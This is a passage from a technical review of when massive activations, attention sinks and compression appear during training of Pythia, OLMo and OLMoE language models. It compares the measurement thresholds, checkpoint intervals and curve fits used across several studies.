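participation ratio     = 1 / Σ p_i²
```

Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues track the maximum-to-median ratio because the original definition of a massive activation (above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median) fails on small models. By the end of training, the largest activation in Pythia-14M is well below 100 and only 83 times the median. It is still far larger than the rest and occurs in the same few channels, much as in larger models. The final ratio is 2,350 in Pythia-1.4B and 3,200 in Pythia-12B.

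Without the threshold, there is no obvious point to call the onset. A fixed ratio of 1,000 would mark the onset at 43% of the final value for Pythia-1.4B and 31% for Pythia-12B, and Pythia-14M never reaches it. Using half the final value works for all three models, but the onset date then depends on how long training continues.

The ratio can also rise because the median falls, and it doesn't identify the token or channel that holds the maximum. If the maximum moved from a full stop to the first token between two checkpoints, the ratio might hardly change. Recording the maximum, its position and the median separately solves both problems.

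The first-token norm ratio is the M/R of the compression theorem. It identifies the massive token but is reliable only when there is just one. Take a text of 100 tokens in which the first token's vector has length 1,000 and the others have length 10, which gives a ratio of 101. If a full stop's vector also grows to length 1,000, the ratio drops to 0.99, as if the first token's massive activation had vanished, even though its vector hasn't changed. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues plotted the length of the first token's vector across checkpoints, which avoids this problem. But that length could also rise because all the vectors are growing.

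### Measuring attention sinks

Gu and colleagues chose 0.3 as the threshold for the sink rate because it is fairly strict without being too sensitive to input length, but they acknowledge that there is no principled way to find the best value. If a head's attention to the first token rises from 0.05 to 0.29, the sink rate doesn't change, but a rise from 0.29 to 0.31 adds a whole head to the count. They report one rate for the whole model, which doesn't show where sinks form, while Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues calculate it for each layer. Both versions miss sinks on other tokens unless researchers repeat the calculation for those tokens.

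*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) instead uses the selectivity ratio, and describes its denominator as the attention each position would receive if the head spread it evenly. With that denominator, the ratio could never exceed 255 in a 256-token input with one target. But the paper reports ratios above a million for some heads, so the denominator must be the attention that the other positions actually receive.

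With that denominator, a head that gives a share a of its attention to one token among T has the following selectivity:

```
selectivity = a × (T − 1) / (1 − a)
```

The ratio of a head's attention on the first token to its mean attention on the other tokens depends on input length. If the first token receives a 0.3 share of the attention, the ratio is 0.3 × 63 / 0.7 = 27 in a 64-token input and 0.3 × 255 / 0.7 = 109 in a 256-token one. Xu classes a head as a first-token head when this ratio is above 30, which corresponds to a share of 0.105 at 256 tokens but would require 0.32 at 64 tokens.

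To see how this affects dates, consider an invented head whose attention to the first token grows steadily and doesn't depend on input length.

| Checkpoint | Attention to first token | Selectivity, 64 tokens | Selectivity, 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.05 | 3 | 13 |
| Step 2,000 | 0.12 | 9 | 35 |
| Step 4,000 | 0.25 | 21 | 85 |
| Step 8,000 | 0.35 | 34 | 137 |

This sink first appears between steps 1,000 and 2,000 by Xu's threshold at 256 tokens, but between steps 4,000 and 8,000 by either the 0.3 threshold or a selectivity of 30 at 64 tokens. On Pythia's schedule, these intervals would correspond to 2.1 to 4.2 billion and 8.4 to 16.8 billion training tokens.

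Two further differences prevent an exact conversion. Xu measures attention from one position near the end of the input, while the sink score also includes early positions, which have few other tokens to attend to. Xu also assigns each head to the pattern with the highest selectivity, so a head with a selectivity of 40 for the first token and 200 for the previous token would not count as a first-token head, however much its attention to the first token had grown.

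Xu also measured chance selectivity using randomly chosen targets at five checkpoints of Pythia 1B. The 99th percentile varied only between about 1.5 and 2.1, so a threshold of 30 is far above it, but the maximum ranged from 7 to 767. The test concerned induction and its earliest checkpoint was step 1,000, so it can't rule out false positives among first-token heads earlier in training.

### Measuring compression

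As the compression theorem implies, one vector with a large norm can lower the matrix-based entropy on its own, and values from inputs of different lengths aren't comparable. Papers also report the entropy on different scales. Some divide it by its maximum possible value to get a number between 0 and 1, while others give it in bits or nats.

The effective rank and the participation ratio both express the same information as an approximate number of directions. Both equal 10 if ten directions have equal shares, but they differ when the shares are uneven. If one direction has 90% and ten others have 1% each, the participation ratio is 1.23 and the effective rank is 1.74. The participation ratio gives less weight to directions with small shares, so it can miss a gradual change among them.

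Papers name these measures inconsistently. Xu's "participation ratio" is the exponential of the entropy, which is the effective rank. Xu computes it on the outputs of one attention head at one position across 2,000 inputs, so a low value means that the head produces nearly the same output for every text, which is different from a compression valley within a text. In the first layer of Pythia models, the value starts at about 60 because untrained heads attend to everything, then falls to between 2 and 30, a drop that would be easy to miss without the step-0 checkpoint.

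*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) applies another effective-rank measure, RankMe, mainly to the last layer. A compression valley lies in the middle layers and ends before the output, so last-layer values alone can't show when it forms during pretraining.

### Locating the onset interval

A single measurement above the threshold is weak evidence of onset, because it may be a fluctuation. He et al. used a stricter rule to determine when word categories become recognisable in the output head. A simple classifier's accuracy had to rise at least five percentage points above its starting value, reach at least 55%, and stay there for three successive checkpoints. A similar rule would work for attention sinks or massive activations.

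Individual checkpoints can also be odd. He et al. found that their set of directions fitted Pythia-1B's output head unusually poorly around step 116,000. Before treating a sudden change at one checkpoint as part of the model's development, researchers should therefore check that it also appears at neighbouring checkpoints.

When checkpoints are far apart, a gradual change can look like a jump. Xu describes a sharp transition in OLMo 1B, where the share of first-token heads rose from 7.4% at 117 billion tokens to 70.3% at 264 billion, 70,000 steps later. A steady increase of 0.9 percentage points per thousand steps would produce the same two numbers, and Xu acknowledges that the real transition could be smoother or sharper.

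Wide intervals between checkpoints also hide the order of events. If sinks and induction heads are both absent at one checkpoint and present at the next, either could have come first.

Internal changes are also hard to compare with a model's abilities, because the model's answers depend on its output head, while sink scores and vector lengths don't. He et al. tested when Pythia-6.9B distinguishes singular from plural subjects. By step 512, a classifier could tell singular from plural almost perfectly using the last layer's vectors, but the model still chose between "is" and "are" at chance. The output head had not yet learned to use the information. An ability dated from the model's answers may therefore seem to arrive later than a sink even if the underlying information was there first.

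### Changepoint detection

Changepoint detection looks for abrupt changes with an explicit rule. In its simplest form, the algorithm cuts a series into segments and represents each by its average. It then chooses the cuts that minimise:

```
squared deviations from the segment averages + penalty × number of cuts
```

More cuts always reduce the deviations, so the penalty determines how large a change must be to justify a cut. PELT, a widely used algorithm, finds the best set of cuts efficiently.

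*The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) applied PELT, a change-point detection algorithm, to 19 Pythia checkpoints. Its index is higher when linguistic information becomes readable more abruptly from one layer to the next. In Pythia-410M, PELT detected a change point at step 256, where the average index rose from 39.6 to 66.0. It detected none in Pythia-1.4B, even though the index reached about 291 between steps 256 and 1,000 and was near zero by step 4,000. Rahbar attributes the extreme values to poor curve fits. In the main comparison of finished models, 23% of the fits hit a numerical cap of 300.

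The cut at step 256 for Pythia-410M is compatible with both a jump in the index and a steady rise. It falls in the middle of the series, with nine of the 19 checkpoints before step 256 and ten from that step onwards. If the index had risen by the same amount at every checkpoint, the best single cut would also have fallen in the middle, because that is where two flat segments best approximate a straight line.

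The simple version of the method also treats every gap between checkpoints as equal, even though the first two checkpoints in Rahbar's series are one step apart and the last two are 79,000 steps apart. A different selection of checkpoints from the same run could move the cut. With so few points, one noisy value or a different penalty could also move it.

He and colleagues calculated six measures of how much the output head changed between neighbouring checkpoints, then looked for a period in which all six were high. To estimate how often this would happen by chance, they shifted each measure in time independently, moving values that ran off the end back to the start. In Pythia, the period from step 512 to about step 1,600 stood out. The probability of such a period arising by chance was 0.005 for the 160M and 1B models and 0.04 for the 6.9B model. For OLMo 2 7B it was 0.12, too high to rule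 out coincidence.

Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues fitted a smooth five-parameter curve to each layer's measurements from 37 checkpoints. The curves explained 98.4% of the variation on average. But they are smooth by construction, so a good fit is weak evidence that no brief jump occurred between two checkpoints.

### Repeating the training run

Most public suites contain only one run of each model, so an onset date usually has no margin of error. Xu trained three 1-billion-parameter models with one random seed each, the number that determines a run's random choices, such as its initial weights. Xu also trained a much smaller model with six seeds, and all six runs learned the same retrieval task, but each used different heads. Claims about particular heads are therefore less likely to hold in another run than those about how many heads become sinks.

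*PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 training runs to the Pythia suite, for a total of ten seeds at each of five model sizes. A researcher can estimate the variation between seeds at a given size by finding the onset interval in all ten runs and reporting the spread.

AI2 has also repeated the beginning of one OLMo run from the same untrained weights. The repeat, *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, and the original series both have checkpoints at steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 (21, 42 and 63 billion tokens). AI2 warns that the two may differ slightly because large training runs are not perfectly reproducible. Since both start from the same weights, even close agreement would not show that these phenomena have the same onset with another initialisation.

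## When do they appear in the Pythia models?

In the Pythia models, massive activations, attention sinks and compression are all absent at step 1 and present by about step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. The sinks probably form between steps 512 and 1,000, a stretch with no public checkpoints. After that, more attention heads keep turning into sinks until training ends at step 143,000. In the middle layers of the larger models, the largest activation is also still growing relative to the median at that point.

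### The first thousand steps

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tracked all three phenomena across the same checkpoints of the Pythia models with 410M, 6.9B and 12B parameters. They used steps 1, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 143,000, and gave each checkpoint the same maths word problem about duck eggs. After every layer, they recorded the length of the first token's vector, the matrix-based entropy and the sink rate at the usual threshold of 0.3.

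They report that the long first-token vector, the low entropy and the sinks emerge together around step 1,000 and stay synchronised for the rest of training. But their onset interval runs from step 1 to step 1,000 (2.1 million to 2.1 billion tokens), so the three could have emerged at different times within it. The plots would look the same if the first token's vector had grown long at step 100 and the sinks had followed at step 900.

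A very long vector automatically lowers the entropy, so what remains open is the timing of the sinks. These nine checkpoints aren't enough to tell whether the sinks appeared before or after the long vector.

### Sink heads in Pythia 1B

Xu sampled the early steps of Pythia 1B more densely and found no first-token heads at steps 1, 8, 64, 256 or 512. The table shows the later counts and the average number of new sink heads per thousand steps since the previous row.

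| Step | Training tokens | First-token heads (of 128) | Share | New heads per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.1B | 0 | 0% | – |
| 3,000 | 6.3B | 14 | 10.9% | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 21B | 38 | 29.7% | 3.4 |
| 38,000 | 80B | 59 | 46.1% | 0.75 |
| 143,000 | 300B | 74 | 57.8% | 0.14 |

Half of the final sink heads exist by step 10,000, and the other half form over the remaining 133,000 steps. Xu found that no head stopped being a sink after becoming one.

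The first 14 sink heads appear in layers 6 to 8 and 10 to 14 of the model's 16 layers, counting from zero. Layer 4 has none at step 3,000, but seven of its eight heads are sinks by step 10,000, and all eight are by the end of training. Layers 0 to 3 never develop any.

Individual heads also become sinks gradually. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared pairs of Pythia checkpoints, setting sink heads aside. Selecting the heads that gave the first token their largest weight missed heads that were still becoming sinks, so the study instead set aside any head in which every later token's attention to the first token had risen between the two checkpoints. A count like Xu's misses these partial changes.

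### Combining the two intervals

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that attention sinks appear between steps 1 and 1,000, while Xu reports a range of 512 to 3,000. If both ranges hold for Pythia models in general, sinks first appear between steps 512 and 1,000, after 1.1 to 2.1 billion tokens. This range can't be narrowed using the public weights because there are no checkpoints between those two steps.

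The two studies share no model, so the overlap holds only if sinks form at about the same step in the 1B model as in the 410M, 6.9B and 12B models. Pythia 1B is also slightly unusual because it is the only Pythia model trained in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a wider range than the usual one. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) leaves it out of a comparison across model sizes partly for this reason.

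The inputs also differ, since Xu used random tokens instead of a maths problem. The difference in thresholds matters less because Xu's is more lenient, at about 10% of a head's attention instead of 30%. A head that doesn't qualify under it at step 512 would normally fail the stricter one too, unless Xu had assigned that head to a different pattern.

In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) tracked a damping effect of sinks across 13 checkpoints of Pythia-410M. If a head's attention pattern is applied repeatedly, differences between tokens can grow for a while before they fade. A sink damps this growth because it draws every token towards the same source. Li measured the damping by comparing each attention pattern with a copy whose weights had been shuffled within each row. The typical head showed no damping up to step 512. The damping then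 reached 14% of its final strength at step 1,000 and about half at step 4,000, and it kept increasing until the end of training.

This places a sink-related change between the same two checkpoints, measured on the same texts at both. It doesn't quite prove that there were no sinks at step 512, because damping may lag behind the attention pattern. Li compared when the sink pattern and damping each reached half their final values, and the sink pattern did so first or at the same checkpoint in 202 of 213 heads. In the smaller Pythia-160M, this held for 15 of 19 heads, below the 90% threshold Li had set in advance.

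The narrower interval applies only to sinks. Xu and Li didn't track massive activations or compression over these early steps, so those could still have appeared any time between steps 1 and 1,000. We also can't assume that massive activations must appear before sinks. When Li held the three largest channels of the finished Pythia-410M at zero or at their median in every layer, average attention to the first token rose slightly, from 0.64 to 0.71. Li tested only eight sequences, but the finished sinks in this model evidently don't depend on those three channels.

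Other attention patterns also develop between steps 512 and 1,000. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) tracked heads that attend to the previous token. In both Pythia-410M and Pythia-160M, the score for this behaviour rose from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000. Induction heads develop in the same period. In Pythia 1B, the finished model's strongest induction head had a selectivity of only 3.9 at step 512, but at step 1,000 Xu measured a selectivity of 125 in one head.

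*PolyPythias* reports that measures of performance and linguistic knowledge generally start to change around step 1,000 and level off around step 10,000, across model sizes and random seeds. This makes it more plausible that sinks also form at a similar step in models of different sizes. But if massive activations and sinks appear at the same time, that is weaker evidence that one causes the other, because so much else in these models begins to change at about that time.

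Sinks form during Pythia's learning-rate warm-up, so a longer or shorter warm-up might well change when they appear. If the warm-up is linear, the learning rate is at 36% of its peak at step 512 and 70% at step 1,000.

### How the largest activations grow

The AI safety company Conjecture gave the first public look at this growth in *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023), before the term "massive activation" existed. Conjecture wanted to see how a network's overall statistics change as it learns, so it examined 142 checkpoints, spaced 1,000 steps apart, of several early Pythia models, then labelled 19M to 1.3B.

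The weights initially followed a bell curve and then developed heavy tails, meaning extreme values became more common. This happened within the first few thousand steps in the feed-forward blocks, and at around step 20,000 in the matrices that produce queries, keys and values. The researchers suggested that the learning-rate warm-up might end around then, but in the published schedule it ends at step 1,430, so the cause must be something else.

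The residual stream also changed within the first few thousand steps, and its outliers were far more extreme than those in the weights. The largest values rose quickly, peaked and then slowly declined. In the larger of the models compared, the peak came later and the decline was gentler. The first blocks never had large outliers, and those in the last layer shrank almost to ordinary size by the end of training. Conjecture suspected that the outliers served a purpose, since the network could remove them so cleanly before the output.

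Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues later tracked the largest-to-median ratio in every layer of all nine Pythia sizes, from 14M to 12B, which gave 188 curves.

The ratio follows one of two curves, depending on the layer's depth. In the first one to three layers and the last one or two, it rises quickly, peaks within the first 60,000 steps and then decays. In the middle layers it rises roughly logarithmically, quickly at first and then more slowly, and is still rising at step 143,000. In Pythia 1B, the ratio peaks early in layers 1, 2, 3 and 16 (counting from one) and keeps rising in layers 4 to 15. The difference is clearest in models with at least 410M parameters.

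The middle layers also reach much higher ratios. The highest final ratio in each model rises steeply with model size up to 1B parameters, levels off, and rises again above 6B. It is 83 at 14M, 2,350 at 1.4B and 3,200 at 12B.

Conjecture plotted the largest activations themselves and saw them decline, while Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues saw the ratio of the largest activation to the median keep rising in most layers. These results could both hold if the median was falling faster than the largest activations.

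McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, observed this in their own small 51-million-parameter model. In its fifth layer, the ratio rose steadily to about 400 over 40,000 steps. The massive activation peaked near step 20,000 and then shrank, but the median shrank faster. They took the median over the channels of the sink token alone, whereas the earlier study took it over all tokens in the layer, so the explanation may not fully apply there. Still, a rising ratio at step 143,000 doesn't show that the activation was still growing.

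### The five-parameter curve

Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues found that one formula could describe both shapes. If t is the training step, the ratio in a given layer is

```
f(t) = A × exp(−λx) × log(x) + K,     where x = γt + t₀
```

Here x is a rescaled training time that starts at t₀ and advances at speed γ. A sets the height of the curve, λ controls how soon it starts to decay, and K is the level it eventually approaches. The logarithm makes the ratio rise quickly and then slowly, while the exponential factor shrinks towards zero and eventually brings the ratio back down.

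At the peak, the slope is zero. Differentiating gives

```
slope = A × γ × exp(−λx) × [1/x − λ log(x)]
```

and this is zero when the bracket is, so x log(x) = 1/λ. Writing u for log(x) turns the condition into u × exp(u) = 1/λ. The solution is u = W(1/λ), where W is the Lambert function, defined as the inverse of u × exp(u). Converting x back into training steps gives

```
t_peak = (exp(W(1/λ)) − t₀) / γ
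```

When A and γ are positive, the bracket is positive before this point and negative after it, so there is only one peak. The peak is visible if it falls between step 0 and the end of the run.

As an invented example, let λ be 0.0677, so that 1/λ is 14.8. Since 2 × e² is also 14.8, W(1/λ) is 2 and the peak is at x = e² = 7.39. Let t₀ be 1 and let γ be 0.2 per thousand steps. The peak then comes at (7.39 − 1)/0.2, or about 32 thousand steps. If γ is ten times smaller and everything else stays the same, the peak moves to about step 320,000, long after a Pythia run has ended. With A = 200 and K = 10, the two curves have these values:

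| Step | Fast layer (γ = 0.2) | Slow layer (γ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 189 | 44 |
| 32,000 | 253 | 99 |
| 60,000 | 223 | 146 |
| 143,000 | 101 | 218 |

The fast layer peaks early, while the slow one seems to keep climbing throughout training. Under the formula, both could follow the same process at different speeds, with training ending before the slow layer reaches its peak.

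Fitted separately to each of the 188 layers, the curve accounted for 98.4% of the variation on average, a mean R² of 0.984. (The study also tried to predict the five parameters from a model's shape.)

The fit shows that the ratio, measured at intervals of several thousand steps, follows a regular course that five numbers can summarise. A simpler curve that rises quickly and levels off fitted poorly, with average scores for the nine model sizes ranging from −0.68 to 0.88. A negative score means a flat line at the average would have fitted better. The late decline in some layers and the long climb in others are therefore real features of the data.

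Smooth curves with a few adjustable numbers tend to fit smooth data well, so the five-parameter curve's close fit doesn't establish that its formula is the law behind the growth. The same study also tried a three-parameter curve that engineers use for systems such as a damped spring after a sudden push, and it scored above 0.96 for six of the nine sizes. The five-parameter curve fitted better, even allowing for its extra parameters, but Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues leave open why the ratio should follow this form.

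The formula is least reliable outside the range of the data. The researchers required λ to be positive, which forces every such curve to reverse eventually and return to K. If a layer climbs throughout the run, its data contain no evidence of a reversal, so a predicted peak at step 320,000 would come from that requirement. The value of K for such a layer is also a guess about training that was never run.

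The curve also cannot show when the rise begins. Its formula has no initial flat stretch, so the ratio starts to rise at step 0 in both columns of the table. With 37 evenly spaced checkpoints, the second comes about 4,000 steps into training, so a real delay of 500 or 1,000 steps would fall between the first two.

### Onset and build-up

Part of the confusion over dates comes from treating onset and build-up as one event. McClendon and colleagues describe step 16,000 of Pythia-410M as "near the emergence onset", but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues see massive activations in the same model at step 1,000. Both make sense if a massive activation appears early and takes the rest of training to reach its final form.

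McClendon and colleagues measured several parts of this development separately in Pythia-410M, using checkpoints from step 1,000 onwards. The set of largest channels settles first. The three channels that are largest at the end of training are already the three largest from about step 4,000. The ratio of the largest channel to the median, measured in whichever layer has the highest value, largely settles by about step 10,000. This is compatible with the long climb in the middle layers, since most of the rise in a logarithmic curve comes early.

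The gap between the leading channels and the rest develops much more slowly. To measure it, McClendon and colleagues sorted the sink token's 15 largest channels by magnitude and took the largest ratio between neighbours, which they call isolation. For example, magnitudes of 200, 180, 170, 10 and 9 give an isolation of 17, because 170 is 17 times 10. In Pythia-410M, isolation starts near 1, which means there is no clear gap. It keeps rising until the end of training, reaching about 17 at step 143,000.

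Over the same period, the medium-sized channels shrink one after another. The top three channels account for 55% of the squared length of the sink token's vector at step 16,000 and 99% at the end of training. Massive activations in the strict sense, meaning enormous values in a few channels, therefore develop mostly late in training, although the vector becomes long much earlier.

The entropy doesn't reflect this late change, because the compression theorem depends on the length of the first token's vector, not on how many channels contribute to it. A vector of the same length spread over 50 channels would compress the representation as much as one with three enormous values. Compression could therefore be close to its final strength while the massive activation is still only half formed.

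| What develops | Model | Progress during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sink heads | 1B | None at step 512, half of the final number by step 10,000, still rising late in the run |
| Damping by sinks | 410M | None at step 512, half of the final strength by step 4,000, deepening to the end |
| Top three channels | 410M | Fixed from about step 4,000 |
| Largest-to-median ratio in the strongest layer | 410M | Largely settled by about step 10,000 |
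| Isolation of the top channels | 410M | Near 1 at first, about 17 at the end and still rising |

A result in *$S^3$* (2026) seems to point the other way. Attention entropy is high when heads spread their attention widely and low when they concentrate it. In Pythia-1.4B, the entire fall in entropy happened within about the first 2% of training, or roughly 2,900 steps. At that stage, Pythia 1B had only 14 of its eventual 74 sink heads.

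The two findings could both be true even if the models were the same size. Attention entropy measures how concentrated a head's attention is, whichever token receives it. A head can therefore form a sink by shifting its attention from the previous token to the first one, without its attention becoming more concentrated. Some of Pythia 1B's early induction heads changed in this way. Attention may therefore do most of its concentrating by step 3,000, while heads continue to shift it to the first token for another 140,000 steps.

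## Do OLMo and other model families follow the same timetable?

Attention sinks appear much later in OLMo 1B than in the Pythia models. Pythia's first sinks form within about 2 billion training tokens, whereas OLMo 1B has none at 52 billion and most of its final number at 264 billion. OLMoE, from the same developer, already has a few at its first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens. Induction heads clearly form before sinks in OLMo 1B, but the Pythia and OLMoE checkpoints don't show which form first. In all three, the number of sink heads grows during training.

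### The share of sink heads

Xu applied the same test to Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B (the July 2024 version) and OLMoE. OLMo 1B is a dense model, so every token passes through all of its weights. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has 64 small feed-forward networks, and a learned router selects eight of them for each token. The table gives the share of first-token heads, defined as before.

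| Training tokens | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| 20–23B | 0% | 3.5% |
| 52B | 0% | – |
| 104–117B | 7.4% | 42.2% |
| 264B | 70.3% | – |
| 419B | – | 50.8% |
| 838B | – | 69.9% |
| 1,350–1,677B | 80.9% | 71.5% |
| 3,048–3,355B | 80.9% | 74.2% |
| 5,117B | – | 75.8% |

Xu calls the OLMo curve a sharp phase transition and the OLMoE curve a gradual ramp. How much the curves differ depends on the scale used to measure the rise. The next table gives the rise over a steep stretch of each curve in two ways.

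| Model | Stretch | Rise in points | Points per billion tokens | Points per doubling of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6.3–21B | 18.8 | 1.3 | 11 |
| OLMoE | 20–104B | 38.7 | 0.46 | 16 |
| OLMo 1B | 117–264B | 62.9 | 0.43 | 54 |

Per token, the "gradual" OLMoE gained sinks slightly faster than the "sharp" OLMo 1B, and Pythia gained them about three times as fast as either. OLMo's rise stands out only relative to how much training came before it, but that difference is real. Xu also tested OLMoE at 41 billion tokens, where its share was between 10% and 30%. Any share in that range limits the rise in each half of the stretch to about 26 points per doubling of training tokens.

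Testing more of the public weights should settle whether OLMo 1B jumped or climbed steadily between its two measurements, at 117 and 264 billion tokens. Xu describes these as adjacent published checkpoints, but Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024) describes a release for every 1,000 training steps. The two checkpoints are from steps 56,000 and 126,000, which would leave 69 untested checkpoints between them.

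Xu's date for OLMo's first sink also needs correcting. One passage puts the sink in layer 4 at step 5,000 (10 billion tokens), but elsewhere the paper reports a share of 0% at 23 billion tokens and no first-token heads in any layer at 52 billion. These reports could all be true only if a head became a sink by 10 billion tokens and stopped being one by 23 billion, which would contradict Xu's finding that sink heads never revert. It is therefore safer to place the onset between 52 and 117 billion tokens.

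### Can architecture explain the difference?

Xu attributes the different shapes to architecture. According to the paper, OLMo 1B and OLMoE were trained on the same corpus, DCLM, a large collection of filtered web pages. If so, the main remaining difference would be that OLMo 1B is dense and OLMoE is a mixture of experts.

The developer's documents contradict this. The model card says that OLMo 1B was trained on Dolma 1.7, a different dataset. OLMoE, however, was trained mostly on DCLM. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) lists a mix of 4,060 billion tokens, 95% from DCLM's web pages and about 4% from Dolma 1.7. Ai2's download page, *OLMoE-1B-7B-0924*, lists the same mix.

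Muennighoff and colleagues also state that OLMoE differs from the OLMo models in several training settings. Its training objective includes two extra terms that keep the router balanced and stable. OLMoE also normalises queries and keys before comparing them, which directly affects the attention scores that produce a sink. One or more of these differences could have changed the curve.

Xu's comparison of Pythia and OLMo 1B, meant to isolate the effect of the training data, has a similar problem. Both models are dense and of similar size, but they use different transformer designs (GPT-NeoX and Llama), and OLMo 1B has twice as many heads per layer.

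Each curve also comes from a single training run, and runs can differ widely. In *How Attention Sinks Emerge in Large Language Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter models for 20 billion tokens. Three baseline runs at learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0004 and 0.0005 ended with sink rates of 54%, 68% and 33%. The sink rate doesn't rise or fall steadily with the learning rate, so chance may account for part of the spread. When such similar models differ this much, it is risky to attribute the gap between two very different ones to any single cause.

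Sinks also formed earlier when every training sequence opened with a special symbol. In another comparison, Peng and colleagues found a sink rate of 36% after 20 billion tokens with the symbol and 10% without it. After 100 billion tokens, the rates were 77% and 80%. The OLMo models have no such symbol, which may have delayed their sinks. The missing symbol probably isn't the whole explanation, because Pythia's training sequences often start mid-document and its sinks still form early.

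### Do induction heads come first?

Xu's main claim is that induction heads form 10 to 20 times earlier than sinks in the two OLMo-family models. OLMo 1B has three strong induction heads by 23 billion tokens, and half of its heads are sinks by 264 billion, a ratio of 11.5. OLMoE reaches the same points at 20 and 419 billion tokens, a ratio of 21.

These ratios compare the start of one process with an advanced stage of another. A model needs only a few induction heads, and Xu's final circuits contain three or four. Sinks eventually form in most heads, so reaching half of all heads takes far longer than forming the first few. The table below instead gives onset intervals for several milestones.

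| Model | Three strong induction heads | First sinks | Half of the final number of sinks | Half of all heads are sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 1.1–6.3B | 1.1–6.3B | 6.3–21B | 80–300B |
| OLMo 1B | 10–23B | 52–117B | 117–264B | 117–264B |
| OLMoE | By 20B | By 20B | 41–104B | 104–419B |

In OLMo 1B, induction heads form before attention sinks. The model has three induction heads at 23 billion tokens and no sinks at 52 billion. The first sinks appeared at 2 to 12 times the token count of the third induction head. This range is wide because each event can only be dated to a wide interval, but the order is the same for any dates within those intervals.

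OLMoE's first public checkpoint already has at least five strong induction heads, and 3.5% of its heads are already sinks, so we can't tell which came first. The ratio of 21 also depends on setting the milestone at 50% of heads being sinks. It would be 2 at 10% and 84 at 70%. By Xu's measure, Pythia 1B would have the largest ratio of all, about 48, even though its first sinks and its induction heads appear in the same interval.

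In all three models, the induction circuit reaches roughly its final size while sinks are still spreading. Xu is right that these are two separate processes, since one can be nearly complete while the other has hardly begun.

Newer OLMo models also learn to copy early. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested OLMo 2 checkpoints on prompts where some labels occurred twice and others once. The 1B and 7B models could both copy a repeated label at the first checkpoint tested, after 21 and 42 billion tokens respectively. Disabling 16 heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token removed the preference for the repeated label, so the relevant circuit was already active. The 1B model took much longer to learn not to copy labels that had occurred only once, doing so between 315 and 839 billion tokens. The 7B model mostly avoided copying these labels at its first checkpoint. Model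 size can therefore shift the timetable within one family, at least for this behaviour.

### Which layers get sinks first?

Xu reports that sinks start in the middle layers and spread outwards in all three models, but never reach the lowest two layers. Pythia 1B fits this description, with none of its first sinks below layer 6 of 16 (counting from zero). So does OLMoE, whose first checkpoint has sinks in layers 7 to 10, 12 and 13. Its layer 2 has none until about 2,500 billion tokens, halfway through training.

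OLMo 1B fits less well. The table groups its first-token heads by layer.

| Layers | 52B tokens | 117B | 264B | 3,048B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 0 of 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 of 16 | 0 | 11 | 14 |
| 3–5 | 0 of 48 | 19 | 39 | 47 |
| 6–12 | 0 of 112 | 0 | 102 | 109 |
| 13–15 | 0 of 48 | 0 | 28 | 37 |

All 19 of the first sinks are in layers 3 to 5, well below the middle of the network. Sinks then spread mainly upwards, because ten layers above these develop them and only one layer below does. Layer 2 acquires its sinks later than layer 4, but in the same interval as layers 6 to 15. Xu's statement that layer 2 lags layer 4 by a factor of 26 relies on the mistaken date of 10 billion tokens for the first sink. With the dates in the table, the factor is about 2.

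Peng and colleagues provide a partial check by training a much larger model from scratch and following its attention patterns. The model is a mixture of experts with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. The first-token sink first appeared in the middle or deeper layers. A broader pattern then temporarily replaced it, in which the shallow layers spread their attention over several early positions. Finally, the mechanism that lengthens the first token's vector settled into the first two layers, so the layers above could use that token as a sink.

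This agrees with Xu that sinks need not form first in the lowest layers. It also helps explain why the lower layers form sinks later, because a layer can't use a long first-token vector as a sink until an earlier layer has produced it. If training moves the lengthening step closer to the input, lower layers become able to form sinks. In OLMo 1B, that step may have started closer to the input than in Pythia 1B or OLMoE, but Xu did not measure the length of the first token's vector.

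### Do heads stay sinks?

Xu screened every head independently at each checkpoint and found that the number of sinks grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia 1B, from 11 to 202 in OLMo 1B and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE. These counts are lower than the shares above imply, probably because Xu used a stricter selectivity threshold of 50 here. At every threshold tested, heads that became sinks were still sinks at all later sampled checkpoints, though the screening would have missed a head that stopped being a sink and resumed between two of them.

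Induction heads were less stable. In OLMoE, the two strongest heads at the first checkpoint had selectivities of 165 and 156, which fell to 3 and 1 by the end of training. Pythia 1B also lost several early induction heads. To test whether these heads still contributed to induction, Xu set their outputs to zero and measured how often the model correctly completed a repeated pair of tokens.

How much early induction heads still mattered at the end of training depended on what they had become. Three in Pythia 1B turned into attention sinks. Removing them lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when they first formed, but made almost no difference at the end of training (a gain of 0.3 points). Removing an OLMoE head that had turned into a sink also made little difference by then (a loss of 0.3 points). But removing another OLMoE head, in layer 6, still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. This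 head had become a duplicate-token head, which attends to earlier copies of the current token, and finding the earlier copy is a step in induction.

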